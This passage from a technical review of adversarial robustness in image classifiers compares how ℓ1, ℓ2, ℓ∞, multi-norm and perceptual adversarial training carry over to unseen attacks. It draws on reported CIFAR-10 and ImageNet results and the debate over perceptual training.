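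The ℓ2 network again has the higher average accuracy, but only because of the JPEG attack, under which it kept 39.7% accuracy and the ℓ∞ network kept 6.9%. Averaged over the other seven attacks, the ℓ2 network kept 10.2% and the ℓ∞ network 10.4%. The transform used in JPEG compression roughly preserves Euclidean length, which may be why the ℓ2 network handled JPEG perturbations better. On these attacks, ℓ2 training doesn't seem to produce more general robustness than ℓ∞ training.

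Both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training gave almost no protection against some attacks. Under the coloured-polygon attack, the ℓ∞ network had 0.7% accuracy and the ℓ2 network had 0.3%.

Kaufmann and colleagues also found networks that scored well on the eight attacks but had no ℓ∞ robustness. A large ConvNeXt-V2 network without adversarial training scored 19.2% on the eight attacks and 0.0% under an ℓ∞ attack at 4/255. Resistance to these attacks can therefore come from something other than ℓp robustness. The result doesn't show that adversarial training is unhelpful, because the network's architecture and training data differ from those of the ResNet-50s.

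### Trends across hundreds of networks

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, looked for trends across 706 networks, most of which they trained themselves. They tested each network under its training attack and six others. Of those six, two were ℓp attacks with a larger budget or a different norm, one changed colours, one warped the image, and two limited the change as measured by a perceptual distance.

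Robustness under one ℓp attack predicted robustness under another fairly well. A linear fit explained more than 70% of the variation in every case, and the fit was better when the second attack used the same norm with a larger budget than when it used a different norm. However, the comparison between norms covered only ℓ∞ and ℓ2, leaving out the ℓ1 and ℓ0 attacks against which ℓ∞-trained networks are weakest.

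Among ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks, ℓ∞ robustness predicted resistance to the colour attack well, but had almost no linear relationship with resistance to warping or to the stronger perceptual attack. Robustness could still have transferred to those two attacks despite the weak correlations. If ℓ∞ training raised every network's resistance to warping by the same amount, for example, the correlation would be zero.

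The table compares three CIFAR-10 networks from the benchmark. The last column shows average accuracy over the six unfamiliar attacks, which include ℓ∞ at 12/255 and ℓ2 at 0.5.

| Network | ℓ∞ at 8/255 (%) | Unfamiliar attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest ℓ∞ accuracy on the leaderboard | 70.7 | 35.8 |
| Trained with hypersphere embedding | 53.8 | 46.2 |
| Trained with a fast one-step method | 43.3 | 24.8 |

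From the bottom row to the top, ℓ∞ accuracy rises by 27.4 points and accuracy under the unfamiliar attacks rises by 11.0. But the middle network, which ranks 70th for ℓ∞ accuracy, does better on the unfamiliar attacks than the top-ranked network, so the training method can matter more than accuracy under the threat model used in training.

Li and colleagues extrapolated the trend to a hypothetical network with perfect ℓ∞ robustness and predicted an average accuracy of only 52% under the six attacks. The estimate is rough because the correlations for some of the attacks are weak, but it suggests that improving ℓ∞ accuracy by existing methods will not produce general robustness.

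Transfer in the other direction, from training on warping or colour changes to ℓ∞ attacks, was also poor. A CIFAR-10 network trained on warping had 86.2% accuracy on clean images but only 0.1% under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255. One trained on colour changes had 8.5% accuracy under the same attack.

Averages over many attacks can also hide complete failure on one. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, 2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Existing defences had improved average robustness, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst-case attack. This result depends on how severe the strongest attacks are, and robustness may still transfer substantially to milder ones.

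*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports a similar asymmetry. Training on ℓp attacks helped against most semantic attacks, but training on semantic attacks seldom helped against ℓp attacks. If the transfer of robustness depended only on how similar the perturbation patterns are, the benefit should be roughly the same in both directions.

### Which predictions the results favour

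Most of these tests change several things at once, so they are better at ruling out strict versions of the three views than at distinguishing between moderate ones.

| Result | Prediction it favours | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 accuracy falls from ℓ1- to ℓ2- to ℓ∞-trained networks | Learned patterns and geometry | Unfamiliar sparsity from larger changes per value |
| ℓ∞ training helps when ten pixels change | Learned features, since robustness extends far outside the threat model | Better features from a generally less sensitive network |
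| Patches defeat a network that resists scattered pixels | Learned patterns, in the broad sense of gaps left by the search | A special weakness to patches from an easier search |
| Larger ℓ∞ training budgets reduce robustness to other attacks | Geometry | A conflict between norms from overfitting to ℓ∞ attacks |
| ℓ2 training beats ℓ∞ training on JPEG attacks but not on the other seven | Geometry | Similar Euclidean size from similar patterns |
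| ℓp training helps against semantic attacks more than the reverse | Learned features, with some conflict between threat models | Shared features from differences in attack strength |

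## Training on several norms or a perceptual distance

When a network fails against a kind of perturbation missing from its training, the obvious remedy is to add that kind. Researchers usually judge the result by union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every threat model on a list. A high union accuracy shows that training covered the list, but only tests on held-out kinds can show whether the network has also become more robust to perturbations outside it.

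### Average, worst case and mixtures

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two strategies, "avg" and "max". Both run a separate attack for each kind of perturbation on every training image. Avg then trains on all the perturbed versions of the image, while max trains only on the version with the highest loss. Suppose ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks raise the loss on an image to 0.4, 2.0 and 2.1. Max uses only the ℓ∞ example, although the ℓ2 example is almost as damaging. Avg uses all three, including the ℓ1 example, which the network already resists fairly well.

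On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and about 7.8 for ℓ1, a network trained only on ℓ∞ had a union accuracy of 16.4%, and one trained only on ℓ1 had 53.1%. Avg training reached 59.4% and max training 61.1%. When tested only on the norm they were trained on, the single-norm networks had accuracies of 71.0% for ℓ∞ and 66.2% for ℓ1, so one network could have reached a union accuracy of 66.2% if gaining one kind of robustness did not reduce the other.

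The avg and max networks classified every training image correctly, so the shortfall appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that such networks may memorise more because they fail to learn features that are robust to both attacks.

An attacker can also blend two kinds of perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh's "affine" attack scales the budget for one kind by β and for the other by 1 − β. For example, to blend ℓ∞ noise with rotations and shifts at β = 0.5, it tries random rotations of up to 15 degrees and shifts of up to 1.5 pixels, half the usual limits. It then adds ℓ∞ noise at half the usual budget and keeps the most damaging result.

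Attacks that mixed ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations did little more harm to the CIFAR-10 network trained on both than attacks limited to one kind, as one would expect of a nearly linear network. Mixing ℓ∞ perturbations with rotation did more harm. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one kind to 56.0% when the attacker could mix them, and on MNIST it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. These networks had trained on both kinds of perturbation at full strength but never on a mixture. Much of their robustness carried over to mixtures, but not all of it.

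### One attack that changes norm as it goes

With avg and max training, each attack searches its own threat model and ignores the others. Maini and co-authors proposed a single attack that searches all of them in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. Their method, Multi Steepest Descent (MSD), repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbed image.
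2. Take the steepest ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ steps from that image, which gives three candidates.
3. Project each candidate into the threat model for its own norm.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest loss and start again from there.

The norm whose step raises the loss most depends on how the gradient is spread across the input values. The CIFAR-10 step sizes were 1.0 for ℓ1, 0.02 for ℓ2 and 0.003 for ℓ∞. If all 3,072 input values have a gradient of magnitude g, a linear estimate puts the gain in loss at about 9.2g for the ℓ∞ step, 1.1g for the ℓ2 step and 1.0g for the ℓ1 step. If only 12 values have that gradient and the rest have none, the ℓ∞ step gains 0.04g, the ℓ2 step 0.07g and the ℓ1 step up to 1.0g. A single search can therefore take a dense step and then a sparse one, which may expose the network to a wider range of patterns than separate attacks would.

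On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 12, 0.5 and 0.03, Maini and co-authors measured union accuracies of 47.0% for MSD, 40.6% for avg and 34.9% for max. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained the same type of network and found that MSD no longer led max, with 43.9% for MSD, 40.1% for avg and 44.0% for max. Max training's union accuracy was nine points higher in the second paper, and its ℓ1 accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 39.4% to 48.6%. The quality of the ℓ1 training attack may therefore matter as much as the rule for combining norms.

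Max training was also hard to tune on MNIST. Maini and co-authors found that only 10% of the settings they tried for it gave a union accuracy above 40%, while about 40% of the MSD settings gave more than 50%. Nearly all the networks appeared more than 50% robust until the group added a gradient-free attack. Training on several norms did not remove the threshold filters that make gradient attacks unreliable on MNIST, although MSD networks could learn fewer of them.

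### Leaving out the middle norm

Fewer norms are needed if training on two extremes also protects against those between them. Croce and Hein tested this with extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), which uses ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks but no ℓ2 attacks. Each batch gets only one of the two, so E-AT takes about as much compute as training on a single norm. E-AT samples the norm in proportion to the network's recent error rate under each. If the network recently misclassified 90% of images under ℓ1 attacks and 50% under ℓ∞ attacks, about 64% of the next batches get ℓ1 attacks.

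The convex-hull result for linear classifiers gave them reason to expect success. The table shows their CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent, for networks trained from scratch and tested at the usual budgets. "Random" training draws one of the three norms for each batch.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| ℓ2 only | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
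| ℓ1 only | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |
| Random | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 40.4 |
| Avg | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| Max | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 |

E-AT never trains on ℓ2 attacks, yet its accuracy against them is slightly higher than that of max and MSD, which do train on them. If the network had learned one sparse pattern and one dense pattern but nothing in between, it should have been weak against ℓ2 attacks.

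The ℓ1-only network already reaches 64.9% under ℓ2, which makes the result less impressive. But that network also starts from a higher clean accuracy, so the number of points lost to the attack is a fairer comparison. E-AT loses 15.5 points under the ℓ2 attack, while the ℓ1-only network loses 21.0 and the ℓ∞-only network loses 24.3. MSD and max, which also train on ℓ2 attacks, lose 15.2 and 14.4. Training on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together therefore seems to add ℓ2 robustness, about as much as including ℓ2 attacks would.

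Croce and Hein ran a harder test on ImageNet, with budgets of 255 for ℓ1 and 4/255 for ℓ∞. With these budgets, the hull argument guarantees a linear classifier an ℓ2 radius of almost exactly 2, and they used 2 as the ℓ2 budget. They started from an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 with 17.7% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks and 0.0% under ℓ1 attacks. One epoch of E-AT, a single pass through the training images, raised these to 41.1% and 24.0%. One epoch of random training, which includes ℓ2 attacks, raised them to 38.8% and 21.1%.

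An ℓ2 attack does not fix how sparse the perturbation is, so these accuracies do not measure the networks' robustness at the index where a nearly linear network should be weakest, about 19.6 on CIFAR-10.

In a small test on MNIST, Maini and co-authors also trained an MSD network without ℓ2 attacks. Leaving them out lowered its accuracy by two points under ℓ2 PGD and by about one point under each of the other norms. This is weaker evidence, because PGD can overstate ℓ2 robustness on MNIST.

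### Larger ℓ2 budgets

Networks trained on the extreme norms can still fail when the ℓ2 budget is well above the radius covered by the convex-hull argument. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods at two sets of CIFAR-10 budgets. One row cites Croce and Hein's 2022 work, so it presumably shows E-AT, and another cites Tramèr and Boneh. The hull radii in the table come from the convex-hull formula, and the accuracies are in per cent.

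| Budgets (ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1) | Hull radius under ℓ2 | ℓ2 accuracy, Croce and Hein | ℓ2 accuracy, Tramèr and Boneh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 0.31 | 64.1 | 63.6 |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 0.61 | 25.5 | 35.7 |

At the smaller budgets, the ℓ2 attack is about 1.6 times as large as the hull radius, and leaving ℓ2 out of training does no harm. At the larger budgets, the attack is about 2.4 times as large, and the network trained without ℓ2 scores ten points lower than one that presumably trained on it. Robustness therefore doesn't end sharply at the hull radius, but the loss appears where the attack exceeds that radius by more.

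The gap appears only at the larger budget, which suggests that the size of the perturbation matters more than its unfamiliar sparsity, as the geometric view predicts. If sparsity were the main cause, a gap should appear at both budgets, because the steepest ℓ2 step has the same sparsity index at any size. The comparison is confounded, though, because the networks in the two rows of the table were trained with different budgets, and at the larger budgets the Tramèr and Boneh network also had much lower clean accuracy (74.6% against 83.5%).

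### Moving robustness between norms

Croce and Hein also took a very large CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ and fine-tuned it for three epochs on another norm or on the two extremes. The table shows its accuracy in per cent.

| Fine-tuning | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 66.9 | 8.1 |
| ℓ2 | 47.4 | 80.0 | 34.0 |
| ℓ1 | 33.9 | 74.7 | 70.2 |
| E-AT | 54.3 | 78.2 | 58.3 |

Three epochs of fine-tuning on ℓ1 raised ℓ1 accuracy from 8.1% to 70.2%. This was nearly ten points above the previous best from any method, but the previous best came from a smaller network. Croce and Hein also fine-tuned an ℓ2-trained network of the same size on ℓ1, which raised its ℓ1 accuracy from 34.6% to 68.9%. A network's initial ℓ1 accuracy was therefore a poor guide to its accuracy after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a network trained without adversarial examples did not give competitive robustness.

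These results favour the feature view. ℓ∞ training seems to give a network something that helps it resist ℓ1 attacks, even if its accuracy under those attacks is poor until it gets a little ℓ1 training. But the network also lost about half of its ℓ∞ accuracy during that ℓ1 training. E-AT preserved more of it and reached a union accuracy of 51.2%, the highest reported for CIFAR-10 at the time, but ℓ∞ accuracy still fell by 11.3 points.

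### Recent gains in union accuracy

Later work has raised union accuracy further. RAMP, a 2024 method by Jiang and Singh, trains a network to produce more similar output scores under attacks in different norms. Jin and colleagues added a penalty on correlations among the outputs of the network's last layer, which they use as a stand-in for correlations among its weights. This raised RAMP's union accuracy from 59.1% to 59.9% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, and from 37.1% to 37.5% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 1.5.

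In the first of these settings, the union accuracy of each of the four methods compared equals its ℓ1 accuracy. Every image still classified correctly under the ℓ1 attack was also classified correctly under the other two, so the union score adds no information beyond the result for the hardest norm. In the second setting, union accuracy is within 0.1 points of ℓ2 accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh had found something similar: most images were classified correctly either under every kind of perturbation they tried or under none. A method can therefore raise its union accuracy by improving robustness to one kind of attack, without making that robustness more general.

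Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, go further and stop asking one set of weights to handle every norm. They train one network on ℓ1 and another on ℓ∞, then draw a curve between the two sets of weights:

weights at t = (1 − t)² · θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) · ω + t² · θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two trained networks, and t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 1/2, the network's weights are a quarter θ₁, a quarter θ₂ and half ω. Training adjusts only ω, using MSD on all three norms at random points along the curve. Robustness to each endpoint's norm is highest near that endpoint, and ℓ2 robustness peaks at two points in between.

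Zhang and Wang take networks from several points on the curve and use them as "experts" in one larger network. The experts have separate weights only in the most sensitive layers, and a small router in each of those layers picks one expert for each input. An attacker could try to steer an image towards the wrong expert, so Zhang and Wang exclude any candidate network that isn't robust enough under its worst norm. Union accuracy was 2.37 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 points higher on ImageNet-100 than with the strongest alternative they tested.

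This design treats robustness to each norm as a partly separate skill. Its gains come from combining several of these skills, which is closer to adding a defense for each norm than to finding one general defense. It was trained on all three norms used to test it, so its gains are little evidence of robustness to other kinds of attack.

### Kinds left out of training

Croce and Hein ran the broadest test on unseen types of attack, using eight that none of the CIFAR-10 networks had trained on. Three attacks change a few pixels by any amount (scattered pixels, patches and a frame around the image), and the other five add fog, snow, Gabor noise, elastic warping or JPEG distortions. If training on several norms only combines the robustness of single-norm networks, the resulting network should do no better on any attack than the best single-norm network. The table compares accuracies in per cent,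 with the norm of the best single-norm network in brackets.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Best single-norm network | E-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels (ℓ0) | 0.1 | 40.9 (ℓ1) | 39.5 |
| Patches | 8.1 | 41.3 (ℓ1) | 37.7 |
| Frames | 2.6 | 26.2 (ℓ∞) | 30.5 |
| Fog | 47.3 | 44.9 (ℓ2) | 34.8 |
| Snow | 3.9 | 35.9 (ℓ∞) | 33.4 |
| Gabor noise | 35.0 | 52.5 (ℓ∞) | 50.2 |
| Elastic | 0.2 | 59.4 (ℓ∞) | 58.6 |
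| JPEG | 0.0 | 25.5 (ℓ1) | 38.7 |
| Average | 12.2 | 40.8 | 40.4 |

A defender who knew which attack was coming and picked the best of the three single-norm networks for it would average 40.8%. E-AT averages 40.4% with one network and doesn't require that knowledge, while no single-norm network averages more than 34.9%. This is useful in practice, but most of the gain appears to come from combining the robustness that single-norm training already gives against each attack separately.

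Only the results on the frame and JPEG attacks suggest that training on several norms gives broader robustness than training on one. All five multi-norm methods beat every single-norm network on both attacks, and their accuracy under JPEG is between 30.4% and 38.7%, compared with at most 25.5% for the single-norm networks. Under fog, every multi-norm network does worse than a network with ordinary training. Different attacks also succeed on different images, so E-AT correctly classifies only 15.9% of images under all eight attacks, compared with 8.6% for the best single-norm network.

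There is even less evidence that training on several norms helps with random damage such as blur and compression, where it did worse than training on ℓ2 alone. Croce and Hein's multi-norm networks classified between 71.3% and 73.6% of such images correctly, about the same as an ordinary network's 71.6%, while a network trained on ℓ2 alone reached 79.2%. In Maini and co-authors' version of this test, MSD reached 74.2%, compared with 82.7% for ℓ2 training and 66.0% for ordinary training.

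### A distance built from a network's features

Another way to widen training is to use a distance that covers many kinds of change at once. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the threat model should include every change that people can't see. No formula measures what people see, so they use LPIPS, a distance that compares an image-recognition network's internal responses to two pictures.

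At each position in each layer, the network produces a list of numbers, one per channel. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, divides it by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, and joins all the lists into one long vector φ(x). The distance between two images is then

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

The square of this distance is the sum, over layers, of the mean squared difference between the scaled lists. A budget of 0.5 therefore allows a sum of up to 0.25. If all the change were in one layer, every list in that layer could turn by about 29 degrees. Slightly warping an image can change thousands of pixel values by large amounts and still leave it close to the original by this measure.

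Laidlaw and colleagues checked LPIPS against about 14,000 judgments from online participants, who saw two pictures for a second each and decided whether they were the same. Across seven types of attack at three strengths each, the average LPIPS distance correlated strongly (0.94) with how often people noticed a difference. For this check, they computed LPIPS from the features of AlexNet, an early image classifier.

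PGD lacks the simple formulas it needs for this distance, so Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks to replace it. Perceptual PGD treats the features as linear near the current image, finds the best step under that approximation, and then moves the result approximately back inside the budget. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) instead maximises

loss − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

For example, with a budget of 0.5 and λ = 10, an image at distance 0.6 gets a penalty of 10 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 1. LPA tries different values of λ to find an adversarial image within the budget. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses a faster version that skips this search and the final projection, so some training images exceed the budget. The features can come from a separate AlexNet or from the network being trained. If they come from the network being trained, the distance changes as it learns.

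### Accuracy on unseen attacks

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100 in per cent. PAT trained on none of the five attacks, while the "random" network trained on one of them, chosen at random at each step.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
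| Random | 78.6 | 38.3 | 26.4 | 61.3 | 1.4 | 32.5 | 0.9 |
| PAT, own features | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |
| PAT, AlexNet features | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 |

PAT more than doubles the union accuracy of ℓ2 training, entirely because its networks are more accurate under warping and recolouring attacks. Under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and JPEG attacks, the PAT networks do about as well as the ℓ2 network or slightly worse.

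On CIFAR-10, PAT with AlexNet features had a union accuracy of 27.8% under four attacks, compared with 21.4% for max training on the same attacks. Under warping attacks, its accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 53.9% for a network trained on warping. PAT was less accurate on clean images, with 71.6% compared with 84.0% for max training, and under ℓ∞ attacks, with 28.7% compared with 49.0% for a network trained on ℓ∞. Manifold regularisation, which involves no adversarial training, reached a union accuracy of 21.2%.

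"Unseen" here means that no one ran these attacks during training. They may still fall within the trained threat model. Laidlaw and colleagues explain PAT's success by noting that the five kinds of attack have similar LPIPS distances, although their ℓp sizes differ enormously, so one moderate LPIPS budget can cover them all. PAT therefore shows that training on a well-chosen threat model can protect against kinds of attack the trainer never listed, but it is weaker evidence that robustness extends beyond that threat model.

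The CIFAR-10 networks trained on the four kinds of attack gained little robustness to perceptual attacks, which were not used in their training and are broader than any of the four. Under Perceptual PGD, avg and max training kept 10.6% and 8.6% accuracy, not far above the 6.3% from ℓ2 training alone. Both kept 1.1% under LPA.

### The dispute over perceptual training

Liang and colleagues dispute that PAT generalises, and they raise three objections.

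One claim is that PAT fails under ℓ1. With a budget of 1,200 on ImageNet-100, an ℓ1 attack reduced the accuracy of both an ℓ2-trained network and a PAT network to 0%. But their own measurements suggest that this budget is far too large to be informative. For the same PAT network, they estimated a mean ℓ1 robustness radius of 408 and a median of 391. These are upper limits, so the true radii may be smaller. An attack with a budget nearly three times the mean should succeed on almost any image, whatever patterns the network has learned. Since both networks score zero, the test cannot show which is more robust. At a budget near 391, PWCF would have failed on about half of the images. Croce and Hein's ImageNet budget of 255 would also have been a more sensible choice.

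Results at smaller budgets are mixed. On CIFAR-10, a PAT network's median ℓ1 radius was 7.29, so its accuracy at a budget of 8 should be somewhat below 50%. Two ℓ2-trained networks had 43% to 44% accuracy at that budget, which suggests no large difference, though the images and attacks differed.

PAT's advantage is clearer in Croce and Hein's tests with attacks that change few pixels. PAT kept 23.3% accuracy when the attack changed scattered pixels and 37.9% against patches, while an ℓ2-trained network with a different architecture kept 13.2% and 25.0%. ℓ1 training did better than both, with 40.9% and 41.3%. PAT therefore seems to help against sparse attacks, but less than training on sparse perturbations does.

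PAT averaged 33.9% accuracy over Croce and Hein's eight held-out attacks, compared with 40.4% for E-AT. It did best of all the networks against fog, but its success against warping did not extend to the elastic attack, which also warps the image. Its accuracy against that attack was 53.5%, below the ℓ∞-trained network's 59.4%. Which method looks more general therefore depends a good deal on the choice of attacks.

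Liang and colleagues also object that perceptual attacks have almost the same sparsity as ordinary ℓ2 attacks. They think this may explain why PAT and ℓ2 training lead to similar accuracy in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests. The explanation fits three of the five attacks well, since the PAT network with AlexNet features is within one point of the ℓ2 network under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and JPEG. But the PAT network is 16 points ahead under warping and almost ten ahead under recolouring. If the two training methods use equally sparse perturbations but produce networks with different strengths, then sparsity doesn't account for everything the networks learn. A broader version of the pattern view, which also considers the position and shape of perturbations, could accommodate this.

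They also object that perceptual attacks have no fixed pattern. When they replaced the ℓ2 norm inside the LPIPS formula with ℓ1, the sparsity of the perturbations changed, and it also differed between LPA and their own solver, PWCF. From this they infer that PAT will probably be vulnerable to unfamiliar patterns, as ℓp training is. They did not train a network with the altered distance, so the inference is untested.

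Attacks on PAT's own threat model provide better support. With the distance and budget unchanged, Laidlaw and colleagues' ImageNet-100 networks kept about 30% accuracy under Perceptual PGD but only about 2% under LPA. PWCF caused an error on every image. Liang and colleagues also ran the fast attack that PAT uses in training. With cross-entropy loss, it exceeded the budget on 73.8% of images and found an error within the budget on only 3.54%. An inner search this unreliable could easily leave the network untrained on large parts of the threat model.

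However, the budget of 0.5 may be too large. Liang and colleagues estimated perceptual radii for 85 images, and all of them were far below 0.5. Networks trained with PAT may be unable to become robust at that distance, in which case their collapse under LPA reflects the size of the perturbations more than their pattern.
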